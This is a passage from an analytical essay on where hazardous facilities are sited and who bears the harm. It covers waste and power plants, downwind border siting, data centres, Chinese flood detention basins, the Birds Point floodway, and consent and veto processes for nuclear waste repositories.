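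A true headcount rule would have moved some of these plants away from them. A circle with a radius of one mile covers about 3.1 square miles, which would contain about 15,700 people in a district with 5,000 people per square mile and about 310 in countryside with 100 per square mile. If a plant does the same harm to each neighbour, the headcount rule puts it in the countryside, unless some advantage of the city site, such as shorter lorry journeys, outweighs the harm to the roughly 15,400 additional people.

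Weak political voice and low population density are separate causes of where facilities are built. A planner who simply counted people would be less likely to put a plant in a poor city district and more likely to put it in a sparsely populated valley. At many of the sites in the waste studies, counting people would have weighed against building, so these sites are not evidence that utilitarian planning sacrifices small groups. The firms seem much more likely to have been minimising their costs, including the cost of protests.

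### Power plants over a century

People may also want a polluting facility nearby because it is useful. *The Social Lifecycle Impacts of Power Plant Siting* (Clay, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, 2025) traced fossil-fuel power plants across American counties from 1900 to 2020. Counties that received their first plant tended to have more people, more manufacturing jobs and better access to coal by rail than counties that never had one. In 1929, 15 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States was lost in transmission, so it made sense to generate power close to customers. In the early twentieth century a new coal plant even raised local house prices.

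Before high-voltage lines spread in the late 1950s and 1960s, a planner who counted benefits as well as harms might have chosen the same populous counties. The lines let utilities supply cities from distant plants, which kept the smoke away from the cities, and growing concern about air pollution gave utilities another reason to build in rural areas. By the middle of the century, people did not want to live near coal plants, and nearby house prices reflected this.

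Clay and colleagues find little sign that counties with larger Black populations were more likely to receive a first plant, apart from a small link in the 1980s and 1990s. After a plant arrived, however, the Black share of the county's population rose relative to counties that never had a plant. The increase was just over one percentage point after three decades and averaged about four points after 50 to 70 years. Counties that received their first plant before 1950 accounted for this increase.

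It is hard to know how much of that increase the plants caused. The early plants went to industrial counties shortly before or during the Great Migration, when millions of Black Americans left the South for northern cities in search of work. Clay and colleagues show that population trends were similar before the plants arrived, but a migration that began later could still have favoured the same counties for other reasons. They treat the Great Migration as an important part of the explanation, along with white residents' move to the suburbs.

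Clay and colleagues' results need not conflict with those for waste plants. A county where 10 per cent of residents are Black might put its only power plant in the one neighbourhood where most of them live. County data would show nothing unusual, while data for a 3-kilometre circle around the plant would show a large disparity. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe movement within counties and probably understate the change. If a plant runs for 70 years, many of the people who eventually breathe its smoke were not there to object or be counted when officials chose the site.

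### People on the other side of the border

Studies of state and county borders test more directly whom decision-makers leave out of their calculations. Suppose smoke from a power plant would reduce the well-being of each person exposed by one point. A site in the state's interior would expose 60,000 residents, while a site near its downwind border would expose 10,000 residents and 90,000 people in the next state. The interior site does less total harm, with a loss of 60,000 points compared with 100,000. But a state that counts only its own residents would prefer the border site, where they lose 10,000 points instead of 60,000. The state's objective excludes the neighbours, who can't vote there, even though they are numerous and may be rich.

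*Gone with the Wind* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) looked for this pattern among major air polluters. An Indiana University announcement, *Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017), gives the sample as 16,211 facilities that pollute the air and 20,536 other industrial sites. The comparison sites were large producers of hazardous waste, which need similar locations but whose pollution the wind can't carry away. The comparison should cancel out the effect of a river or motorway that draws both kinds of facility to a border.

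According to the researchers' summary for the American Journal of Political Science, the odds that a facility was an air polluter rather than a waste producer were 22.4 per cent lower at the site farthest upwind than at the downwind border. The effect was stronger for highly toxic emissions. It was also stronger in states that used more incentives to attract heavy industry and weaker in states with strong environmental programmes, which suggests that policy contributed to it.

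Morehouse and Rubin (2026), in *Downwind and Out*, applied a simpler test to coal plants. Plants need cooling water and many borders are rivers, so a plant on a border is not suspicious by itself. But a plant has no technical reason to prefer the upwind or downwind side of a county. Morehouse and Rubin therefore asked whether the part of the county downwind of each plant was smaller than the part upwind, which should happen about half the time by chance. They repeated the test for states and for natural gas plants, which need similar connections to the grid but pollute much less. An earlier version in Morehouse (2022), *Environmental Policy Across Terrestrial Space*, gives these results:

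| Where the downwind area is smaller than the upwind area | Coal plants (514) | Gas plants (1,254) | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the county | 56.8% | 49.4% | 50% |
| Within the state | 53.9% | 45.8% | 50% |
| Within both | 34.8% | 25.0% | 25% |

The county result amounts to about 35 more coal plants than expected by chance. The 25 per cent in the last row assumes that the county and state results are independent, which is doubtful where a county line is also a state line. The gas plants are therefore probably a better benchmark, and they show no sign of the pattern at any level.

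Morehouse and Rubin modelled the path of these plants' emissions and found that half left the state of origin within six hours, and 99 per cent left the county. Morehouse argues that the choice of site within a county still matters to local officials, because it affects whether the smoke first passes over the county's main town.

The test measures land rather than people, so it can't show how many outsiders were harmed or whether the chosen sites reduced the total harm. It also can't distinguish officials who wanted to protect their voters from firms that wanted fewer complaints. But the difference between coal and gas is hard to explain unless somebody considered where the smoke would go and gave less weight to people across the border.

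### Data centres move to thinner places

Data centres, a newer kind of unwanted facility, use a great deal of electricity and water, make noise, and often have diesel backup generators. They also bring tax revenue and some jobs, so a community may want one. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, cites research suggesting that the economic benefits are weaker or negligible in rural counties.

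Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, used an industry database from February to compare more than 3,000 operating data centres with more than 1,500 planned ones. They found that 87 per cent of the operating centres were in urban areas, while 67 per cent of the planned ones were in rural areas. Of the planned centres, 39 per cent were in counties that did not yet have one.

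In *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) matched a commercial dataset of 5,105 existing and announced data center campuses to census tracts. They used 2020 population figures throughout, so the trend reflects where companies build rather than how the populations of those places have changed.

| Data centres in the tract | People per square km | Median income | Share in poverty | Non-Hispanic white share |
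|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened 2010–2023 | 1,534 | $95,200 | 14% | 50% |
| Opened 2024–2025 | 610 | $112,900 | 9% | 55% |
| Planned for 2026–2030 | 383 | $91,600 | 11% | 60% |
| None | about 2,080 | about $85,700 | 14% | 58% |

The pattern for data centres is nearly the opposite of the one for waste plants. Data centres are going to thinly settled places that are not especially poor, and the planned ones are going to slightly whiter places than average. The planned tracts still have a mean density of nearly 1,000 people per square mile, about twice the reactor benchmark, although a few crowded tracts may be raising that mean.

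Developers may choose these places for reasons other than low density. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* describes a study of 4,283 data centres in which local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of location. Developers also like the sites of closed coal plants, where the grid connections remain. The same study places 97.5 per cent of data centres in metropolitan areas or the smaller urban regions that the census calls micropolitan, and presents this as a challenge to the idea that data centres are rural. This can be reconciled with the Seets and Radde analysis because American metropolitan areas consist of whole counties, so a field an hour from the city centre can count as metropolitan, and because most of the rural data centres in that analysis haven't been built yet.

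All these figures depend on incomplete lists. Ma counts only about 1,300 purpose-built data centres in operation by 2024, less than half the number in the database that Seets and Radde used. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues warn that companies will not build everything they have announced. They also assign each campus to the tract that contains it, the same method that hid most of the racial disparity around waste plants. A large rural tract can look prosperous on average even when a poorer settlement lies right next to the campus.

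Studies of the areas nearest to data centres do find some disparities. Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026) reports an analysis of 550 data centres, which found that the areas within a mile tended to have disproportionately many people of colour and above-average air pollution. The sample covers only about a tenth of American data centres, so the result may not hold for the rest. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* likewise finds that, within a mile of the centres it covers, people of colour face more nitrogen dioxide and diesel pollution. Some of that pollution may come from older industry or roads, so the finding does not show how much the data centres added.

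Evidence on whether developers choose sites for data centres where people can't resist is thinner still. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues suggest that small rural communities may lack the lawyers and planning staff to negotiate good terms, but they did not measure this. For *Data Center Blocking Ain’t Class Warfare*, a quick study that the data scientist Geoff Holtzman calls "non-rigorous", Holtzman linked 1,479 operating, proposed or cancelled centres to census data. According to Gadget Review's *Working-Class Neighborhoods Are Resisting Data Centers*, the study found that residents resisted 19.0 per cent of projects in the poorest neighbourhoods and 3.8 per cent in the wealthiest, and that developers cancelled 28.2 per cent of the projects that met resistance and 5.2 per cent of the others. If those figures are even roughly right, residents of poor neighbourhoods do sometimes resist. The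 figures don't show that protests caused the cancellations, since opponents may have concentrated on projects already in trouble.

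## Flood diversion in China and on the Mississippi

Companies rarely publish why they chose one site over another, but a government that plans to flood inhabited land has to decide in advance where the water will go. China does this on the largest scale. Its flood detention basins are low-lying areas beside major rivers, where people farm and run businesses in normal years. When a severe flood has filled the reservoirs, officials evacuate residents and let the river into the basin, which lowers water levels in cities downstream.

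Hu and Wang (2024), in *Government and Nature*, describe how officials diverted the Huai River into the Mengwa basin for 46 hours in July 2007, storing 250 million cubic metres of water. The water covered more than 12,000 hectares of farmland and forced more than 3,000 people to move. Many villagers in the Huai basins live on raised mounds that stay above the water. In 2020 Mengwa took another 375 million cubic metres, according to The Japan Times. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the lifespan of 3D flood structures*, found that basins on the Hai River held 2.7 billion cubic metres during a much larger flood in 2023, and that most of it drained within two weeks.

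The principle behind this is in Article 2 of China's Flood Control Law, *中华人民共和国防洪法(2016 修正)* (2016), which requires local interests to yield to overall interests. A draft revision, *中华人民共和国防洪法修改草案* (2025), keeps that wording and adds that people and their lives come first.

### Why these places

The basins are densely settled. Hu and Wang put their population at 15.3 million, about 1.1 per cent of China's total, on 0.3 per cent of its land. That is about 500 people per square kilometre, more than three times the national average and over twice the density benchmark for American reactor sites. The 2000 list named 96 counties. Designated counties average about 853,000 residents, compared with 633,000 in other counties, and have more light at night, which usually indicates more economic activity.

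Elevation explains the choice of counties much better. Designated counties average 45 metres above sea level, and other counties average 561 metres. When Hu and Wang compared counties within the same city region, lower ones were more likely to be on the list, while night light had no clear effect once they accounted for geography. They found no evidence that the government deliberately picked poorer counties.

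That conclusion calls for some caution because a county is much larger than a basin. Only about a fifth of the people in the designated counties live in the basins, so county figures could miss poor villages there if the county town is busy, just as figures for large census tracts missed poor neighbourhoods near American waste plants. Comparing counties within a city region also can't show why officials protect one region at the expense of another.

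Elevation determines which places can hold floodwater, but the value of what lies downstream seems to matter more in officials' decisions to flood them. In 2023, according to an expert cited by Global Times, the basins at Zhuozhou, south-west of Beijing, helped protect the city of Tianjin and the Xiong'an New Area, a state development project. The Japan Times describes Mengwa as a rural area that contributes less to the country's output than the industrial zones and transport hubs it protects.

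A headcount might often lead to the same decision as a comparison of economic value, because even a crowded basin can have fewer people than the city the diversion protects. Dai, van Doorn-Hoekveld and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with distributional effects of flood risk management in China*, say that the protected population is much larger, though they know of no exact figures. To tell whether headcount or money drove the decision, we would need cases where the more valuable area had fewer residents. The available evidence therefore rules out sparse settlement as the reason for choosing these places, but it doesn't rule out a comparison of population size.

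Designating a basin for flood storage can also make it look like a better choice later. Dai and colleagues argue that much of the poverty in these areas comes from planning restrictions on development rather than from nature. In its compensation rules, the *蓄滞洪区运用补偿暂行办法* (2000), China's State Council also told local governments to control population growth in the basins and organise people to move out. If these policies work, planners will find fewer people and less property there each time they redo the calculation, whether they count people or money.

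### What designation cost

Hu and Wang used satellite measurements of night light to track growth because county output figures before 2000 were unavailable and later official figures may be unreliable. Designated counties differ from others in ways that could affect their growth, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Hu and Wang therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares the designated counties with a weighted average of undesignated counties, chosen so that its night light followed the same trend before the policy. The estimated effect of the policy is how far the two diverge afterwards. They left out the protected cities, and the neighbours of those cities and of the designated counties, because the policy might have affected them too.

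In 2010 the government added 20 counties to the list and removed 10, which allowed a second test. To study investment, Hu and Wang compared firms just inside a county's border with firms just outside it.

| Outcome | After joining the list | After leaving the list |
|---|---|---|
| Night light, 2000 list | −10.7% | No removals |
| Night light, 2010 changes | −7.8% | No clear change |
| New firms, 2010 changes | −15.9% | +16.8% |
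| Fixed investment, 2010 changes | −19.7% | +25.7% |

The fall in light corresponds to a loss of about 3 per cent of output, or roughly $10 billion a year across the 96 counties. A county can bear this cost just for being on the list, even in years when it isn't flooded. Factory output fell by about 18 per cent in the counties added in 2010, while farm output barely changed. Firms seem to have avoided places where the government might flood their buildings and machines.

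Firms invested more once the threat had gone, which supports that explanation. But the estimate for new firms is uncertain because only ten counties left the list, and it is not statistically distinguishable from zero by one of Hu and Wang's two measures of uncertainty. Night light did not recover in the decade after removal, which Hu and Wang call a scarring effect. The investment figures may overstate the national loss, because a firm that avoids one side of a border might invest on the other.

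Hu and Wang found no sign that people left. However, they measured the registered population, and Dai and colleagues note that basin residents often work in cities while keeping their registration at home. Those who stay may have few good alternatives. In a survey at Mengwa that Hu and Wang cite, 93 per cent of residents were dissatisfied with the subsidy for moving and 94 per cent with the destinations on offer.

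### Whether the gains exceed the losses

The basins do protect cities. Hu and Wang simulated a severe flood on the Yangtze with and without diversion, using a hydrological model they had checked against past floods. Without the basins, the simulated flood covered 45 per cent more of Wuhan, a major city on the river.

Hu and Wang built an economic model of 176 counties in the Huai River region to find out whether this protection is worth its cost. In the model, manufactured goods can move between counties but workers can't. Firms decide whether to open, and owners decide how much to invest, before they know whether a flood will come. A flood lowers factory productivity by 5.9 per cent. They fitted the model to the years from 2000 to 2010, then moved 45 per cent of the designated counties' floodwater to the cities those counties protect and let wages, prices and investment adjust.

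Hu and Wang found that total output in the Huai region was 0.06 per cent higher with the basins than without them, and that the benefits exceeded the costs at every rate of diversion they tried. They value the gain at about $3 billion a year, but for $3 billion to be 0.06 per cent of total output, that output would have to be $5 trillion, which is closer to the whole Chinese economy in 2009 than to one river basin. *Essays on economics of natural disasters in China*, Hu's doctoral thesis (2025), also reports a gain, but in national output.

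The cost side has a bigger problem. In the model, the policy widens the output gap between the designated counties and comparable ones from 2.9 to 3.0 per cent. Hu and Wang report this as a "sacrifice effect" of 3.46 per cent, and they take its closeness to the 3 per cent loss they estimated from night light as support for the model. But the 3.46 per cent is the proportional growth in the gap, not a loss of output. The model's loss of output is only about a tenth of 1 per cent, some thirty times smaller than the night-light estimate.

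This could change the result. Nineteen of the 176 counties were on the 2000 list. If they produced a proportionate share of the region's output, a 3 per cent loss there would reduce the total by about 0.3 per cent, five times the net gain. The model may also understate the gains to the cities, so the policy's benefits could still exceed its costs, but that conclusion is much less certain than it first appears.

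Even a reliable estimate would measure output rather than well-being. The model leaves out deaths, ruined homes and the strain of repeated evacuation. It also counts a lost yuan the same whether the person losing it is rich or poor, and Hu and Wang found that residents of designated counties earned about 18 per cent less than similar people elsewhere in the same city region. Their comparison covers only six designated counties and doesn't show that the policy caused the difference.

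### Taking the richer counties off the list

Hu and Wang also used the model to test whether China has designated too many counties. They ranked the designated counties by productivity, adjusted for flood exposure, and removed the most productive first. The top 15 per cent contributed about 3 per cent of the net gain, while those between the 10th and 40th percentiles contributed more than half. They conclude that the government is overprotecting cities and could spare the productive counties with little loss of net gain. Hu's thesis adds that doing so would greatly improve equity.

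Taking richer counties off the list would help those counties and leave fewer people under the threat of deliberate flooding, but the poorest counties would remain on it. Suppose three designated counties have average incomes of 40,000, 60,000 and 100,000 yuan, and removal would raise a county's income by 3 per cent. Removing the richest would raise its average to 103,000 yuan, while the poorest would stay at 40,000. Inequality among the three would increase, and there would be no improvement under a maximin rule, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off fare.

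The result also depends on where the water goes. In Hu and Wang's calculation, some of it returns to the protected cities. In a real emergency, officials might instead fill the remaining basins more often or more deeply, which would leave the poorest counties worse off than before. Hu and Wang concede that their economic ranking may not be hydrologically feasible.

Productive places rank higher for sparing because flooding them destroys more output. This argument weights losses by money, so it would leave the burden with people whose losses look small in money terms. Removing the poorest counties from the list would do more for equity, but in this model it would also give up more of the gain. Hu and Wang's other proposal, to transfer some of the cities' gains to the designated counties, would help the people who remain on the list without changing where the water goes.

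### What flooded residents receive

The Flood Control Law promises compensation or relief after officials use a basin. The 2000 rules set three aims for the payments: to secure residents' basic living standards, to help farming resume, and to stay within what the state could afford. Full repayment was not among them. Dai and colleagues give the main rates:

| Loss | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Crops | 50–70% of average annual output over the previous three years |
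| Commercial livestock and forestry | 40–50% of the same average |
| Housing | 70% of the damage |
| Farm machinery, working animals and major household goods | 50% of the damage |

These rates covered only direct losses. Residents received nothing for damaged soil or for burglaries while they were away. They also received nothing for the designation of their area, although Hu and Wang's results suggest that designation does lasting harm. Only people with permanent household registration in the area could claim, so a farmer from elsewhere who rented a field and lost the crop got nothing.

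After the 2023 flood, Hebei province made a first round of payments worth 1.19 billion yuan (about $164 million) to residents of more than 700 villages in seven basins, mainly for crops, according to China Daily. Payments for housing and other property were to follow. Zhang, Du and Yang (2024), in *Post-flooding work ensures residents live in comfort*, cite local government figures that put direct losses in Zhuozhou alone at 19.48 billion yuan. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the payments went to several cities and much of the damage in Zhuozhou may have been outside the basins, but they show that the first payments were small relative to the scale of the disaster.

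Some residents also complained that they had received no warning. In BusinessLIVE's *Chinese flood victims criticise state over lack of help* (2023), one carpenter said that water four metres deep had caused more than 300,000 yuan of damage. Even if all of that had qualified for the 70 per cent housing rate, he would still have lost at least 90,000 yuan. Several residents had reported their losses to officials but had not yet heard back.

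The government revised the compensation rules in June 2025. Farmers without local registration and owners of housing in the basins can now claim (Wang 2025, *Revised compensation mechanism to cover wider set of stakeholders*). Provinces can request part of the money early when losses are severe. The central government pays 70 per cent and the province pays the rest. The scheme previously covered only working animals, but it now also covers livestock that owners can't move in time (Dawn, *Flood-hit China expands social security net as extreme rain takes toll*). These changes correct some serious omissions. But the stated purpose of the State Council's *Measures for Compensation for the Use of Flood Detention and Storage Areas* is still to compensate for losses from storing floodwater, which doesn't seem to include the investment a county loses by being on the list.

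The protected cities still don't pay the basins directly. Dai and colleagues note that the law requires those who benefit to compensate the basins, but that nobody has put this into practice. They cite an estimate that using one large basin would require 2.5 billion yuan in compensation, which they call an enormous burden on the governments that have to pay it. Yet if a diversion saves more than it destroys, the people it protects gain enough to cover the loss. A government that can't afford full compensation may be failing to collect from those people, or the diversion may be worth less than its supporters think.

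Partial compensation can also distort later decisions. Suppose opening a basin would spare a city 100 million yuan of damage and cost the basin's residents 120 million. Total damage would be lower with the gates shut. But at a rate of 60 per cent, compensation would come to only 72 million, so an operator that counted compensation instead of damage would open the gates.

There is no evidence that Chinese operators make this mistake, but software will make it important to check. The water ministry wants digital replicas of the basins to support forecasting and more intelligent operation, according to Huanqiu's *水利部启动实施蓄滞洪区建设管理三年行动* (2025). In *Understanding the tradeoff between the flood risk and the hydropower benefit*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled the joint operation of reservoirs and a detention basin and found that the damage coefficient they chose strongly affected the balance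 between flood risk and hydropower. A coefficient based on past compensation would build the underpayment into every later decision.

### Birds Point

The United States has a similar scheme on the Mississippi, but it paid in advance for the right to flood the land. The Birds Point–New Madrid Floodway covers about 130,000 acres in Missouri and dates from flood-control legislation of 1928. On 2 May 2011 the Army Corps of Engineers breached the levee at its edge to let the river in, according to the US Court of Federal Claims in *Big Oak Farms, Inc. et al v. USA* (2013). This lowered the river upstream and protected places such as Cairo, Illinois.

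Cairo had about 2,800 residents at the 2010 census, and about 200 people lived in the floodway. A headcount therefore favoured the breach, even without the other communities it helped. Comparing property values would have given a closer result, because Cairo was a poor town and the floodway contained a lot of productive farmland. Unlike the Chinese basins, the floodway was a sparsely populated area flooded to protect a larger number of people.

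The government had long held perpetual flowage easements, or permanent rights to flood the land, over most of the floodway. It had none over about 20,000 acres because it contends that this land would flood anyway, according to Midpage's *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2017). Unlike the Chinese rules, an easement compensates an owner for the threat of flooding. But the money goes to whoever owns the land when the government acquires the easement, and a tenant who loses a crop decades later may receive nothing.

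Landowners sued after the breach, arguing that the government had taken their property without the just compensation the Constitution requires. Midpage's *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2012) explains that the flood had left sand and gravel on their fields and that the two sides disagreed about what the easements covered. The US government (2013) replied that a single flood could not be a compensable taking. The court was still ruling on the case in March 2017, nearly six years after the breach, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2017).

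In an order published by Justia, the court asked both sides to address whether the landowners had gained more than they lost from the floodway and the plan behind it. Unlike the usual sum of everyone's gains and losses, this comparison leaves out Cairo's gains. Suppose the plan had saved a farmer $300,000 in earlier floods and the breach cost him $200,000. He would be better off overall and might have no claim. If the breach had cost him $400,000, Cairo's gains could not offset his net loss of $100,000.

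Other American cases show that compensation can depend heavily on property law. About 372 farmers along the Missouri River claimed that changes in how the Corps managed the river had caused repeated flooding. In Justia's *Ideker Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the appeals court agreed that there had been a taking and overturned the lower court's refusal to compensate them for lost crops. Louisiana oyster farmers lost their oysters in 2019, when a spillway stayed open for 123 days to protect New Orleans. The trial court dismissed their claim because they had not shown a property interest that the Constitution protects, according to Mitchell Williams' *Fifth Amendment Taking*, and they appealed. Before 2025, tenant farmers in China's basins faced a similar obstacle, since they could lose an entire crop and have no right to claim for it.

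## What happened where communities could refuse a facility

Landowners in the Birds Point floodway could seek money after the breach, but they had no right to keep the levee closed. A veto applies earlier, before anyone builds or floods anything. The best evidence on vetoes comes from the decades-long search for places to bury nuclear waste, in which different countries have let different people refuse. A deep repository also resembles the facility in the siting example, because one district takes the waste and very many people elsewhere each gain a little.

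| Repository | Who could refuse | Could anyone overrule them? | Offer to the host | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | The state | Yes, a majority in both houses of Congress | $10–20 million a year if Nevada gave up its right to object | No waste stored, but still the only site named in law |
| Olkiluoto, Finland | The municipal council | No | Tax revenue, a lease on a manor house and a loan for an old people's home | Licensed in October, not yet open |
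| Revell, Ontario | A town and a First Nation | The developer promised not to, but the promise is not law | C$10 million and a C$50 million centre for the town, undisclosed sums for the First Nation | Site chosen in 2024, federal review under way |

### A veto that Congress could override

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to study several sites before the president chose one. By 1986 the department had three finalists, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles from Las Vegas.

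Few people lived close to any of the three sites, so headcount doesn't explain why Nevada's was the only one left. Cost might explain it, because the department expected Yucca Mountain to be the least expensive site and had ranked it first overall. Political power might also explain it, because the Speaker of the House was from Texas and the majority leader was from Washington State, while Nevada had two of the 435 representatives. O'Hare (2011), in *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting and Local Opposition*, notes that the 1987 change looked to some people like "political muscle".

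The law let Nevada object to the president's final choice, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override the objection. Nevada's governor objected in April 2002, and the House overrode the objection by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Nevada had about 0.7 per cent of the country's population, so a veto that a national majority could cancel protected it little more than a headcount would have. The state was also offered money but never took it. Even $20 million a year would have been only about $17 for each person living in Nevada in 1990.

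Nevada nevertheless stopped the repository by other means. It refused permits and went to court, and in 2007 Nevada senator Harry Reid became Senate majority leader. The Obama administration then cut the project's funding. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn’t* (2026), the government had spent nearly $15 billion on a site that has never held spent fuel. A state with the same legal rights but no powerful senator might well have the repository by now.

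According to The Algoma News' *Handle With Care* (2026), the commission that President Obama set up to find a new approach to nuclear waste concluded that Yucca Mountain had failed because of the process, not the science. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether a consent-based search would have found a willing host in the United States.

The veto also belonged to the state, not to the people nearest the site. *Protecting Communities and Individuals When Siting a Nuclear Waste Disposal Facility* (Brubaker, 1996) reports that over 75 per cent of Nevadans strongly opposed the repository, while many of its neighbours to the west, who expected to profit, approved. O'Hare cites research in which opposition within Nevada grew with distance from Yucca Mountain.

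In August 2026 Nevada's senators introduced another bill to block the Yucca Mountain site permanently (Portuondo 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). This time the White House largely agrees. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho 2026) describes a proposal to change the law so that the Energy Department can work with states willing to take waste. By late July the administration had chosen five candidate states, and more than 95,000 metric tons of waste were waiting (Patteson 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*).

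Residents may not agree to host a facility even when their governor does. West Virginia's officials offered a site near Harpers Ferry to store nuclear waste, and residents learned of it only when a newspaper obtained the proposal through a records request. The governor called the report "fake news" and withdrew the offer days later, according to nuclear-news' *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026). A critic pointed out that half the property was a protected battlefield and the other half was underwater.

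### Finland and Canada ask first

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act bars the government from approving a nuclear waste repository unless the host municipality's council agrees. The waste company Posiva studied four municipalities and chose Eurajoki, which already had the Olkiluoto nuclear power station. The council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000, and parliament approved the project the following year.

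The Finnish government granted an operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for a spent-fuel repository. The licence came 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The safety regulator must still carry out an inspection before Posiva can start operations, and Posiva has given no start date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

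Eurajoki may be a poor guide to what other places would do. Its residents had lived beside reactors for two decades, and O'Hare finds that local support tends to grow as nuclear facilities run without accidents, partly because people who dislike them move away. The power station also already stored its spent fuel there, so Eurajoki would have had nuclear waste even if it had refused the repository.

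The veto may have made agreement easier. O'Hare reports that in Sweden, which also chose a municipality with a nuclear plant, the waste company's implicit promise of a veto helped it begin investigating sites. People may tolerate a risk more readily if they know they can stop it. In Finland, though, the council consented once, to an operation that Posiva expects to continue into the 2120s.

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, a nonprofit funded by the owners of the waste, promised to build a repository only where it had willing hosts. It began looking in 2010 and chose the Revell site in northwestern Ontario in 2024, after the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed. About 77 per cent of participants in Ignace's vote were in favour. Wabigoon Lake described its own vote as willingness to go on to detailed studies, not approval of the project.

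Ignace received C$10 million in May 2026, or roughly C$8,300 for each of its 1,200 residents. An American Nuclear Society article reposted in nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026) reports that members of Wabigoon Lake received payouts in 2025, but the terms of their agreement are not public. The NWMO will also build a C$50 million centre of expertise in Ignace, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026).

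In June 2026 ministers nominated the repository as a project of national interest. According to World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026), the listing would shift the regulator's attention from "whether" the project should go ahead to "how". That could be a problem for a community that agreed only to further study, because the government might decide whether to go ahead before the studies are complete. The public can comment until 15 January, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026).

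Ontario Power Generation wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste beside Lake Huron, but promised not to do so without the Saugeen Ojibway Nation's support. In 2020 the Nation's members voted against the project by 1,058 to 170, and the company dropped it. But the waste stayed in storage at a nuclear station in the Nation's traditional territory.

The Kebaowek First Nation had no such promise. It challenged the approval of a disposal facility for low-level waste at the Chalk River laboratories, north-west of Ottawa, relying on a Canadian law meant to implement the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights. A judge ordered further consultation, but on 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal overturned that decision and upheld the approval. The declaration does not automatically prevail over inconsistent Canadian law (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically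 prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). Kebaowek had a right to be consulted, but it would have needed a developer's promise or a clearer statute to refuse the facility.

### When an offer of money lowers support

One way to seek consent from a community that can refuse a facility is to offer payment. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in 1993 by surveying 305 people in a part of central Switzerland where the authorities were considering a repository. Interviewers asked whether they would accept one in their community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, and support fell to 24.6 per cent.

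The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, in a place where the median household earned about $4,600 a month. When interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one person changed their answer.

Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996), in *The old lady visits your backyard*, attribute the drop to residents rejecting what they saw as a bribe and to money crowding out public spirit. On this view, many residents were willing to accept the waste out of duty, because somebody had to take it, but the offer of money made the request a commercial transaction.

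People might instead have taken a large payment as a sign of a large danger, although few respondents said they saw such a link. They might have been holding out for more, but then the higher offers should have persuaded more of them. The order of the questions is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Everyone heard the unpaid version first, and someone who had just agreed to help for nothing might resent then being offered money. Putting each version to a separate group would have been a better test.

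A real vote also turned out differently in 1994, when the residents of Wolfenschiessen, the village the developer had chosen, agreed to host the repository after being offered compensation. Frey and colleagues propose that a "compensation cycle" can eventually win a host's support, so their results don't mean that payment never works. But the canton of Nidwalden, which includes the village, voted against the repository in 1995 and again in 2002. Parliament then abolished the cantonal veto, and in 2022 the waste agency proposed a site in the north of the country, close to the German border.

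The form of compensation may matter as much as the amount. O'Hare finds that people are less likely to object to benefits in kind, such as medical care or a new school gym, which work better than cash because they help to keep life as it was. Guarantees against a fall in house prices might do the same. All of these still depend on the host community having a real choice, because a benefit is not much of a concession if the facility will be built anyway.

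### Hold-outs and blocked projects

Critics of vetoes usually object that they let a few people block something that would benefit many. O'Hare, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, explains why small groups often win even without a veto. Suppose a facility would be worth $10 to each of 10 million people and would cost each of 500 residents $40,000. The gain is $100 million and the loss is $20 million, so under the sum rule the facility should be built. But hardly anyone would give up an evening for $10, while the residents might spend months fighting the facility to avoid losing $40,000 each.

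Harm concentrated on a few people can be hard to see in a total, but it also gives them a reason to organise. This helps only those with the time, money and connections to organise. A community with a formal veto can at least refuse a facility without needing a good lawyer.

When several communities can each veto a facility, bargaining can fail even if everyone could gain. Suppose a facility is worth $100 million and would do $10 million of damage in each of five communities. That leaves $50 million to share after full compensation. If each community holds out for $25 million, the demands total $125 million, which is more than the facility is worth, so nobody builds it.

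A developer can reduce this problem by keeping other sites available. More than twenty Canadian communities expressed interest at the start of the NWMO's search, so none could expect to get whatever compensation it demanded. Congress instead narrowed the American search to one site, which gave Nevada a strong reason to fight and left the government with no alternative.

*Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, a chapter in a National Academies volume from the 1980s, tries to steer between a free veto and simple imposition. *Hazardous Waste Facility Siting* sets out five principles:

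- Some people will have to bear risks on behalf of others.
- Where reasonable, society should avoid a risk instead of reducing it or paying for it.
- The people who benefit should share the remaining risks, so that these do not fall on a few.
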